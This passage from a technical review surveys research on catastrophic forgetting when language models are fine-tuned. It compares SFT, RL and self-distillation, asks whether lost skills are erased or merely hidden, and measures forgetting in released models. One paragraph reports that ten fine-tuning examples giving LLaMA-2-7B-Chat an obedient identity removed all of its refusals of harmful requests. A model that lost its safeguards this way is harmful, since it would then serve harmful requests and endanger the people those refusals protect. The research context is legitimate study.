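| GLM4-9B, entropy weighting | 39.4 | 72.7 |

In the 32-billion model, the most informative case, entropy weighting kept 96% of the large gain in mathematics and cut the general loss from 3.2 points to 1.1. In GLM4-9B, about two thirds of the general loss remained with entropy weighting. The smallest model gained only about a point in mathematics under any method, and most of its general loss under SFT came from CLUEWSC. In the two larger models, the KL penalty greatly reduced learning but did not reduce forgetting. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that staying close to the base model is enough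 to prevent forgetting, but a different penalty strength might have done better.

Diao and colleagues call confident conflicts, where the model confidently predicts something other than the training token, the primary cause of forgetting. This is partly because excluding tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability nearly eliminated forgetting. But in a related experiment that excluded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the model scored 65.6 in mathematics, apparently lower than Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning. The model may therefore have learned nothing useful from the data, which would make it a poor test of what causes forgetting.

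They also argue that these tokens produce especially large gradients, but the tokens' low probability accounts for most of that. If the dataset's token has a probability of 0.05 and one other token has 0.95, the gradient over all the scores has a length of 1.34. If 20 tokens, including the dataset's, have 0.05 each, the length is 0.97. Low entropy therefore makes the gradient at the output less than 40% larger. Weighting tokens by their probability instead, as an earlier method does, reduced Qwen3-4B's mathematics score to 63.5 and still left general ability at 78.1, so entropy seems to be a better guide to which tokens to skip. The drawback of using entropy is that the model is harder to correct wherever it is confidently wrong.

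### When reinforcement learning forgets

RL does not always spare older skills. In Ding and colleagues' four-stage RL sequence, mathematics ended below its starting score. Other cases vary in how closely the training data follow the current model:

- *CapTrack* (2026) reports an average loss of about 4% after GRPO training on legal material, mostly in following instructions and keeping to a format. The reward may simply not have covered these.
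- *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method that learns from stored data that the current model may not have produced. All its training runs eventually collapsed to a score of zero, until a penalty for diverging from the initial model prevented the collapse.
- Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained robot models by RL on one task after another and found forgetting of at most one percentage point on three benchmarks. But removing any one of large-scale pretraining, LoRA or on-policy RL increased forgetting significantly.

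A model trained with RL can also forget within a single task while its average score rises. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, found that models lost the ability to solve some problems as they learned to solve others. Under GRPO, if a model always solves a problem, all its answers receive the same reward, so the problem's gradient is zero and nothing protects the solution from updates driven by other problems.

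### The same training on different answers

The cleanest way to separate data from algorithm is to keep SFT fixed and change who writes the answers. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, did this with a set of mathematics problems. One dataset had only final answers, one had solutions by GPT-4o, and one had correct solutions by a copy of the model that had gone through RL. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

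| Training | New mathematics test | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| RL | 49.3 | 90.2 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| SFT, final answers only | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT, solutions by GPT-4o | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| SFT, solutions by the RL model | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

On the three older tests, SFT on GPT-4o's solutions lowered scores by 10.0 points on average, while SFT on the RL model's solutions lowered them by 0.2 and RL itself by 0.6. The source of the solutions therefore accounts for the whole difference between SFT and RL here. Training on final answers alone was by far the worst, probably because the model learned to skip the intermediate steps.

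The training data explain less of the gap between SFT and RL in a second experiment, in which a vision model learned to solve jigsaw puzzles. Its accuracy at locating objects in pictures fell by 37.5 points after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, by 8.6 after SFT on the RL model's reasoning and by 0.6 after RL. Switching from GPT-4o's reasoning to the RL model's therefore removed about 78% of the gap. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as RL did, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

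Reasoning from a model that is bad at a task can still be good training data for it. Zhang and colleagues took reasoning from a model that still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles and attached the correct answers. SFT on this text taught the puzzles about as well as SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning did, and it preserved older skills much better.

They attribute this to the RL model's text having low perplexity, which means that the base model assigns its tokens high probability on average. They add that influence is symmetric, so if pretraining on old knowledge made this text more likely, training on the text should support the old knowledge. This argument relies on the first-order rule, which holds only for small steps. In the smaller vision model, GPT-4o's text generally scored lower on their own measure of interference but caused more forgetting.

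The style of a teacher model's answers may suit some student models better than others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. However, only the Gemma model had already been through instruction training, so it also had more to forget.

Developers can make outside answers more like the model's own without RL. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), the model rewrites each reference answer in its own words and then trains on the result. *RAFT* (2026) warns that rewriting can change an answer's meaning unless the developer checks the quality of the rewrites.

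In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a copy of the model, given the reference answer, as the teacher. The model being trained generates its own answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. On a tool-use task, giving the model the reference answer raised its success rate from 42% to 100%. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. When they trained a model on three tasks in turn, it kept each skill, whereas a model trained by SFT lost each skill once training on the next task began.

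It also matters whose attempts the teacher corrects. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained with a similar method learned programming with little forgetting, while a model trained by SFT on the initial teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more.

### How much a lower learning rate can do

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the view that a model needs its own data to avoid forgetting in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They reran several of these experiments with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. For a fixed number of passes over the data, smaller batches mean more steps, so a model can still learn the task through small updates.

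With the gentler settings, Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.03 fewer points on tool use, the new task, but lost 9.27 fewer points on older abilities. In a rerun of the most severe case of SFT forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, Llama 8B on MMLU, SFT on the same kind of outside answers but with different settings matched RL's gain and caused essentially no forgetting. When a model was trained on chemistry and then on tool use, lowering the learning rate and batch size in only the second stage was enough to preserve its chemistry performance.

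Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own initial answers. It reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less, even with more passes over the data. Batch size may explain the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues used large batches of 64 or 128. The trade-off curves in *RL's Razor* covered many settings, but the lowest SFT learning rate for language models was 0.00001, so the curves may have missed better settings.

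Self-distillation also caused forgetting when Joshi and colleagues chose its settings only for performance on the new task, but it was less sensitive to the choice of settings than SFT.

At the usual learning rates, the source of the answers accounts for most of the difference in forgetting between SFT and RL. It accounts for all of the difference in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment and about three quarters in their puzzle experiment. The parts of the RL algorithm that researchers have tested separately, such as learning from wrong answers and the KL penalty, contribute little. But training on outside answers need not cause severe forgetting if the training steps are small enough. These findings could both be explained if fresh answers from the model and small steps each limit unnecessary change to the model. Repeating the mathematics experiment with the learning rate tuned separately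 for each dataset would show how much advantage the model's own answers still have.

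## Whether the skill is erased or only hidden

When a model scores lower on a test after fine-tuning, the training may have destroyed the knowledge or procedure behind the skill, or the model may still have it but no longer apply it to the test's prompts. In the second case, it may skip its working, answer in the wrong format, or treat a mathematics problem as small talk. Anyone who uses the model as it stands gets the same bad answers either way, but a hidden skill should take much less effort to restore than an erased one.

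*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this idea to a 2024 paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities. The "implicit inference" in that paper's title is the model's inference of which task it is being given, since a prompt rarely names the task. Fine-tuning can bias that inference towards the new task.

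### How to tell the two apart

| Test | If the skill is erased | If the skill is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain briefly | As slow as for a model that never had the skill | Much faster |
| Change the prompt | The score stays low | The score may recover |
| Probe the activations | The information is missing | The information is still there |
| Undo a small part of the weight change | Little comes back | Much may come back |

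A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of the text from the model's activations. It can find information that the model no longer uses. A new prompt can fail to bring out a skill that the model still has. Editing the weights to restore a skill is an informative test only if the edit is small, because undoing all the weight changes from fine-tuning would restore any skill, erased or not.

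Retraining is the easiest test to misread, because a model can relearn a skill quickly even when no trace of it remains. In the two-parameter example from the section on curvature, training on A and then on B to convergence leaves the parameters at (−1, 1). Training on B alone ends at the same point, so no trace of A remains. A single step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 still cuts A's loss from 20.5 to 0.4, because the loss is steepest in the direction that needs correcting. Fast recovery is therefore evidence that the skill survived only if a model that never had it learns it more slowly from the same data.

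### Old facts that come back

Testing a model on facts avoids this problem, because learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal anyone else's. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

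They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they started from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and to 96% when they started from the last one. The retraining data contained none of the tested facts, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. The comparison understates the recovery because the low score required only the first token of each answer to be correct, whereas the recovered score required the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task.

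Their safety experiment is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals restored the rate to about 99%. Ung and colleagues similarly restored safety with about 113 examples. Quick recovery alone doesn't show that the original safety training survived, because a habit as simple as refusing may take only a few examples to learn from scratch.

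Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return without retraining on them. They pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns and employers. The answers for the first group came from the first half of a list, and those for the second group came from the second half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of facts about the first group fell to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer above all others in the first half of the list for 86% of these facts.

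They explain the collapse with a simplified memory in which each fact has a key, a vector that represents the subject and the question. Training on n new facts moves the activation h_a of an old fact at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\, \delta_b \approx -\alpha\, \bar{\delta}$$

Here k_a is the key of the old fact, k_b is the key of new fact b, and δ_b is the gradient of b's loss with respect to b's activation. All the keys overlap by about α because the questions have the same form, so every old fact moves in the same direction, set by the average gradient.

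Suppose the correct city has a score of 5, its best rival in the same half has 3, and the shift raises a city in the other half from 2 to 6. The model now gives the wrong answer, but subtracting the shift of 4 restores the right one. Subtracting the shift doesn't remove the smaller changes that differ from fact to fact, and these cause the slow decline. The partial recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each activation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart too, so training reduces it.

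Palit and colleagues then tested this in OLMo-2-1B with 422 facts, of which it knew 87%. They fine-tuned it either on invented people or on real products and their manufacturers. For every weight matrix in the transformer's layers, they found the single direction in which the weights had changed the most and removed that part of the change. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. The table shows recall of the old facts:

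| New facts and training step | Fine-tuned model | Main direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products, step 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products, step 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The main direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared length of a typical weight change, so most of the lost recall depended on a small part of the update. Removing that direction also lowered recall of the new products at step 400 from 100% to 66%. However, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, compared with 72% for the ordinary run when it first reached 66% on the new products, so the edit did more than undo some of the training.

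### Mathematics after unrelated training

This test doesn't work for mathematics, since practice on half of the problems teaches methods that also solve the other half. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tried other ways to separate the two explanations. Qwen3.5-9B-Base could already solve 94.7% of a set of 221 competition problems. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 of its own correct solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions once each. Both copies then went through further training that taught no mathematics:

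| Later training | Repeated solutions | Each solution once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| One pass over 8,544 general instructions | 86.0 | 94.8 |
| 20 updates on instructions, at three times the learning rate | 59.3 | 94.7 |
| 20 updates on bare answers to puzzles, at three times the learning rate | 22.5 | 94.8 |

For these scores, Sheikh started each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. After the harsher instruction training, neither copy reasoned before answering if the marker was left out, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Without it, the copy that had seen each solution once seemed to have lost most of its mathematics, but it still scored 94.7% with the marker, so its whole loss came from not starting to reason.

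The copy trained on repeated solutions was harder to restore. It often stopped early even with the marker, so Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let it continue. Doing so raised its score from 59.3% to 71.7% after the instructions, but only from 22.5% to 26.1% after the bare answers. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, this meant the model had lost its competence.

Retraining contradicted that conclusion. After the harsher instruction training, one update on correct solutions to new problems raised the score from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap to the other copy. To check that these examples weren't teaching the model mathematics again, Sheikh trained it for 20 updates on chat responses that showed how to open, continue and finish a line of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. This closed 98% of the gap after the instruction training and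 97% after the training on bare answers. The mathematics must therefore have survived, and the failure to recover it by prompting didn't show that it had been erased.

All of this training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so full fine-tuning might do more lasting damage. The base model was already good at mathematics. In another experiment, Sheikh taught it an efficient way to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, a task it had almost never managed within the token limit. After the harsher instruction training, no copy could still do it, however often that copy had seen each solution. A procedure newly learned in fine-tuning may be much easier to lose than one learned in pretraining.

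### Models that never had the skill

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes the comparison that most recovery experiments lack.

The researchers compared models that once had a skill with models that had never trained on it, counting the tokens each needed to learn it. Chess models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that once had it, even when both started with the same probability of a legal move. Among models of a text notation for molecules, those new to the skill needed 4 to 11 times as many.

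The advantage was much smaller in 300-million-parameter models trained on web text. Models that had never trained on subject–verb agreement needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had trained on it before, so in some cases they learned it faster. Fast relearning can therefore reflect a trace of the old skill, but in a model of ordinary language it may be due as much to the model's other knowledge.

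*Lost but not erased* (2026) revives Hetherington's measure of savings to test speech models that switched from one language to another, as some adopted children do. These models relearned their first language faster than models that had never been trained on it. The researchers also swapped layers between the two kinds of model to locate the advantage.

### How long a hidden skill lasts

A skill can start out hidden and disappear later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half when generating text. But they could still interpret those rules in text they were given, and their activations still represented the rules correctly. That ability faded only after fine-tuning for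 orders of magnitude longer.

The two losses depended differently on the learning rate η. A steady push moves a parameter a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. Random variation between batches moves it a distance proportional to only η√t, because many steps cancel out. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random drift. The change in output matched a steady push and the loss of internal representations matched random drift, so tripling the learning rate made the models stop using the rules three times as soon and lose their representations nine times as soon.

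Two further experiments support this explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, and the representations still faded at the same rate. Pulling the parameters back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the fading, but the models stopped using the rules just as quickly.

In a model trained on English and French text, the gap between losing the behaviour and losing the underlying skill was much shorter. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning on English, the model stopped writing French, and after about step 100 its internal representations of French began to deteriorate. If French returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered it almost immediately, but afterwards it relearned French much more slowly. The facts in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues survived 62,500 steps, but at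 a learning rate of only 0.000005.

Luo and colleagues also compared relearning with training from random parameters, though in only one run. Models that had stopped using the rules, but whose representations of them had not yet faded, relearned the three higher levels of the grammar faster than a new model learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, they relearned only the highest level faster. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while probes could still detect them, because training first had to undo their suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a skill was erased either.

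### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which can restore some of what SFT damaged. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, so a model could not succeed just by learning the original rule.

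LLaMA-3.2-11B did best on the changed rule at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, although its accuracy on the original rule kept rising. Its formatting errors had levelled off by checkpoint 50, so better formatting can't explain the improvement after that. Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800.

RL restored some of the lost accuracy when it started from LLaMA checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, but accuracy never exceeded that of the best SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the RL algorithm, which needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn. Recovery worked when the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the original rule.

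Since training used the original rule, the recovery suggests that RL revived a more general skill at arithmetic. But RL may also have taught that skill again, because it rewards any correct equation, whereas SFT rewards only the one in the dataset. Starting RL from the model before SFT is not a useful control, because that model gives too few correct answers for RL to reinforce. The experiment also tested a skill that rose and fell within one training stage, which is different from losing mathematics during training on dialogue.

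To find out what had changed inside the models, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into three parts:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of U and V are the singular vectors, which give the matrix's main output and input directions. The singular values in Σ give the strength of each pair of directions. Fine-tuning barely changed the singular values, and restoring them to their levels at the OOD peak made almost no difference. Restoring the singular vectors had a much larger effect, so the paper concludes that forgetting comes from the rotation of these directions.

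That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because if the values hardly change, putting all the old vectors back almost recreates the old weights, which would restore performance whatever caused the loss. Partial restoration is more informative. In LLaMA, restoring the 768 strongest directions recovered performance on the changed rule, while performance on the original rule fell significantly only when the top 2,560 were restored. The results for Qwen are unclear, since the paper describes it as largely unaffected in one place and as recovering significantly in another.

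Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, adjust the weight change after training instead of partly removing it. They freeze both the original model and its LoRA update, then learn how strongly to apply the update at each token:

$$u = W h + \lambda\, \Delta W h$$

A λ of 1 applies the update as usual, 0 switches it off, and a negative value reverses it. The method chooses λ to make the model's predictions more certain. It scored 1.9 to 6.1 points higher in mathematics than an earlier method that reweights tokens during SFT. This suggests that a fixed update can help at some tokens and hurt at others. But the result doesn't test whether SFT erases old skills, because the original weights remain intact and setting λ to 0 everywhere restores the original model.

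### What hidden skills mean for the proposed causes

The first-order rule predicts how much a training step raises the loss on an old task, but not whether the step damages the knowledge or only access to it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy collapsed during the first 150 steps, when the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, but almost all the facts survived. Gradient conflict can therefore cause only a loss of access. Some of the conflict between mathematics, code and dialogue may likewise come from differences in the form of the answers. Rewriting all the answers in one style and measuring the gradients again would test this.

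But removing a conflicting direction did not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues averaged the direction of the early damage over ten runs and kept later training at right angles to it, but accuracy on the old questions rose only from 11.2% to 13.3%. The direction varied too much between runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.4. Freezing the lower layers raised accuracy to 44.2%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 76.9%.

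Hidden skills are hard to explain if forgetting comes from merged features. If fine-tuning replaced two feature directions with one, later layers could no longer distinguish the two features, and a few examples of how to format reasoning should not be enough to separate them again. Sheikh's results therefore count against merging as the main cause of that loss. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found is also interference between overlapping representations, but it leaves the differences between old facts largely intact.

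Damage that only hides a skill can still be hard to reverse. The drift in output embeddings could make a word unlikely even if the rest of the network still represented its meaning, but when Han and colleagues tried to subtract the drift after training, it helped little.

The distinction may also explain why a small amount of replay can protect a skill. In the simplified memory, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, because it counteracted the common shift. It raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%, because it did little to stop the slower changes to individual facts. The 430 mathematics examples that Dong and colleagues replayed may have worked in a similar way, since training a new model on the same amount of mathematics data alone brought it to only 12.7% on GSM8K.

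## How much forgetting occurs in ordinary post-training

Most of the severe losses described so far come from experiments in which researchers train a model on a few narrow datasets, one after another. Post-training, the training between pretraining and release, usually uses broader data, and developers can test old skills as they go. Researchers can measure how much a released model has forgotten by comparing it with the model it was trained from.

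### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 pairs of models on about 100 tests and subtests. They checked each question before and after a stage of training, rather than only comparing average scores. Forgetting is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before and wrongly after. Backward transfer is their term for the share that went from wrong to right.

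An invented test of 100 questions shows why this matters:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 58 | 12 |
| Wrong before training | 12 | 18 |

The model scores 70 both times, so the average suggests that nothing happened. In fact it lost 12 answers and gained 12 others.

Some of these changes may only be luck. On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess correctly before training and wrongly afterwards without forgetting anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of lucky guesses from the average score a and the number of options k, and subtract the forgetting they expect from chance:

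$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

With four options, the correction in the example is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so forgetting falls from 12% to 9%. The gain falls by the same amount. For its own example, a drop from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, the paper mistakenly gives an adjusted figure of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.

This correction is too small if models guess at random. A question the model guessed correctly before training is more likely than others to be wrong afterwards, because the model still doesn't know the answer, but the correction treats it as equally likely. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. If it takes the same test again with no training in between, it will get 7.5% of the questions wrong after getting them right the first time (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75).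 The formula removes 3 percentage points of this and leaves 4.5 as apparent forgetting.

Real models probably guess more consistently than that. Harmon and colleagues found similar trends when they used only questions on which a model's results agreed across repeated runs. They also tested Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they believe changed little during its training. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, which roughly indicates the noise for a strong model.

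### What released models lost and gained

These are the adjusted figures for each kind of training, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code, Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 billion | 6.7 to 8.5 | 8.2 to 11.0 |
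| Instruction tuning, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model, four models | 5.4 to 9.3 | 10.0 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning training on small datasets, five models | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
| Reasoning training on large mixed datasets, three OpenThinker models | 2.9 to 12.6 | 5.3 to 9.7 |
| Reasoning training on code, two Nemotron models | 14.9 and 17.7 | 5.8 and 6.7 |
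| Training on mathematics, OpenMath2, 8 billion | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues classify forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above 20%. Most releases show low forgetting, and those trained to follow instructions or to reason usually gain at least as much as they lose. The large losses come from narrow training on code or mathematics. The table's range for models trained from a base model leaves out one exception, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4%, partly because it often failed to use the required answer format and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

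Instruction tuning raised the estimated share of answers the Llama model knew only from 54.5% to 55.1%. This small net increase combines a loss of about one answer in nine with a slightly larger gain.

Losses and gains fell on different subjects. Each cell gives the percentage lost, then the percentage gained:

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | QwQ-32B, reasoning training | OpenMath2, mathematics training |
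|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 and 19.3 | 1.5 and 22.5 | 17.1 and 6.9 |
| Mathematics, written answers | 1.6 and 11.8 | 1.1 and 54.8 | 1.9 and 14.6 |
| Logic | 10.9 and 17.0 | 2.8 and 11.8 | 24.2 and 6.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 and 15.1 | 2.2 and 13.8 | 24.8 and 3.6 |
| Language | 10.4 and 8.9 | 7.9 and 9.7 | 20.9 and 7.2 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 and 10.8 | 13.2 and 9.0 | 33.8 and 2.8 |
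| Culture | 25.3 and 3.9 | 15.7 and 2.9 | 49.9 and 0.5 |

The culture category consists of only two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films, and "general knowledge" includes a test of counting objects. Neither category is therefore good evidence that a model has lost a wide range of facts, even though the culture figures look alarming.

Harmon and colleagues also prompted the two kinds of model differently. They gave base models a few worked examples, since these models often don't answer properly without them, and asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step without examples. They acknowledge that some of the gains in mathematics and logic therefore come from making existing skills easier to use.

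OpenMath2 shows that a narrow training stage can cause forgetting even in its own subject. It solved many more problems that required a written answer, but lost more multiple-choice mathematics questions than it gained. The smaller Nemotron code model showed the same pattern, losing 16.6% and gaining 10.4% on multiple-choice mathematics, but losing 11.4% and gaining 15.8% on written problems. Harmon and colleagues found that code models sometimes replied with a number when the test asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Some of this forgetting therefore hid skills that the models still had. Using another language model to find the answers corrected the most extreme results but left the overall trends unchanged.

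Comparing released models can show how much they forgot, but it is less reliable for showing why, because the models differ in data, starting point, training method and amount of training. Harmon and colleagues found that varied data was associated with less forgetting. They found no systematic difference between SFT and RL, but that comparison is weaker evidence than experiments that changed only the training method or the source of the answers.

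### Distilling and merging specialists

Developers can avoid training on one narrow task after another in several ways. The Nemotron and Jupiter recipes described earlier use a single mixed stage or reuse old data in later stages. Developers can also use distillation, in which a strong model generates answers and a second model is trained on them with SFT.

DeepSeek and the Qwen team each trained a model from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into the base model, while the Qwen team used reinforcement learning to produce QwQ-32B. The distilled model lost 6.0% and gained 10.0%, and QwQ lost 5.4% and gained 10.3%. SFT on another model's answers therefore need not cause much more forgetting than RL when the base model is large and the data are good, although the two projects differed in many other ways.

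Developers can also train specialists separately and merge their parameters. Pipatanakul and colleagues, whom Harmon and colleagues cite, merged a model adapted to a particular language with a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 in 2025. They wanted to add reasoning while keeping the language skills. Harmon and colleagues tested the simplest form of merging, a weighted average of the parameters before and after a stage:

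$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The results depended on how far training had moved the parameters. They measured this as the length of the change divided by the length of the starting parameters:

| Model | Size of the change | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker, 7 billion | 1.8% | A small overall improvement |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | About 20% | Collapse into repeated words and phrases |
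| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 87% | Losses relative to both original models |

The best OpenThinker blend took 80% of its parameters' values from the earlier model. Compared with OpenThinker, it lost 6.6% of the answers on a broad set of exam questions and gained 12.1%. In mathematics, however, it lost slightly more than it gained, so it recovered general knowledge but lost some of the new skill. The OpenThinker3 blends lost 26% to 34% of the answers relative to either original model.

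Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits two other results. Zhu and colleagues successfully merged RL specialists, whose parameters had barely changed. *CapTrack* blended models trained on legal text with the originals and found that giving more weight to the original reduced forgetting but also reduced what the model had learned about law.

### Skills that multiple-choice tests miss

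Harmon and colleagues did not test programming or open-ended conversation, and most of their tests were multiple choice. Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage. In their SFT experiments, scores on these tests were fairly stable, while most of the decline was in tasks where the model had to write something, including code, mathematics and replies to harmful requests.

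*CapTrack* covers more of what users notice. It starts from seven finished models of 4 to 80 billion parameters and trains them further on legal or medical material, mixed with general data. This resembles what a company does when it adapts a released model. The results are percentage changes from the original model, and the SFT results on legal material include:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
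|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% | – |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

Losses in mathematics and code accounted for most of the decline in the first row. Llama's performance across languages fell by up to 29.4%. The last row shows a change in behaviour more clearly than a loss of ability, because shorter replies are not always worse.

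A standard test can fail to detect forgetting. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a general knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. Replacing the legal data with general instructions did not consistently reduce forgetting in the models tested, so narrow subject matter was not the only cause.

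The training method made a larger difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Under matched conditions, it lowered performance by less than 3% on average, compared with 12.7% for SFT. Running DPO after SFT also recovered some of the losses, reducing Llama's decline in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. A model released after preference training may therefore show less forgetting than it did after SFT alone.

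The way developers choose training settings may also help explain the gap between experiments and releases. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the settings that maximised the science score raised it by an extra 2.2 points but lowered scores on older skills by 7.1 more points. With gentler settings, the model learned science, tool use and law in turn without catastrophic forgetting. A developer who tests old skills while tuning the settings would avoid many of the losses found in experiments that tune only for the new task.

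Careful tuning did not remove every trade-off. With the tuning that best balanced gains and losses, SFT gained 23.3 points on American bar exam questions but lost 9.9 elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points, while self-distillation gained 18.5.

The distance the parameters moved did not differ noticeably between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that did not. This suggests that distance is a poor warning sign for forgetting, though it may determine whether two models can be merged.

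### When reasoning data helps other skills

Fine-tuning on mathematics can also improve a model's performance on code and science. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Their main dataset had 20,480 mathematics problems with correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, including its full reasoning with false starts and checks. They trained base models, which had not yet been instruction-tuned, for eight passes over the data.

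Forgetting depended heavily on the length of training. After one pass through the training data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other reasoning tests, and it had become worse at following instructions and at conversation. With more training, these scores rose above their starting level, so testing only after one pass would have shown a seesaw effect that did not last. The model's answers became very long early in training, when it often explored unproductive paths, and then grew shorter as performance improved.

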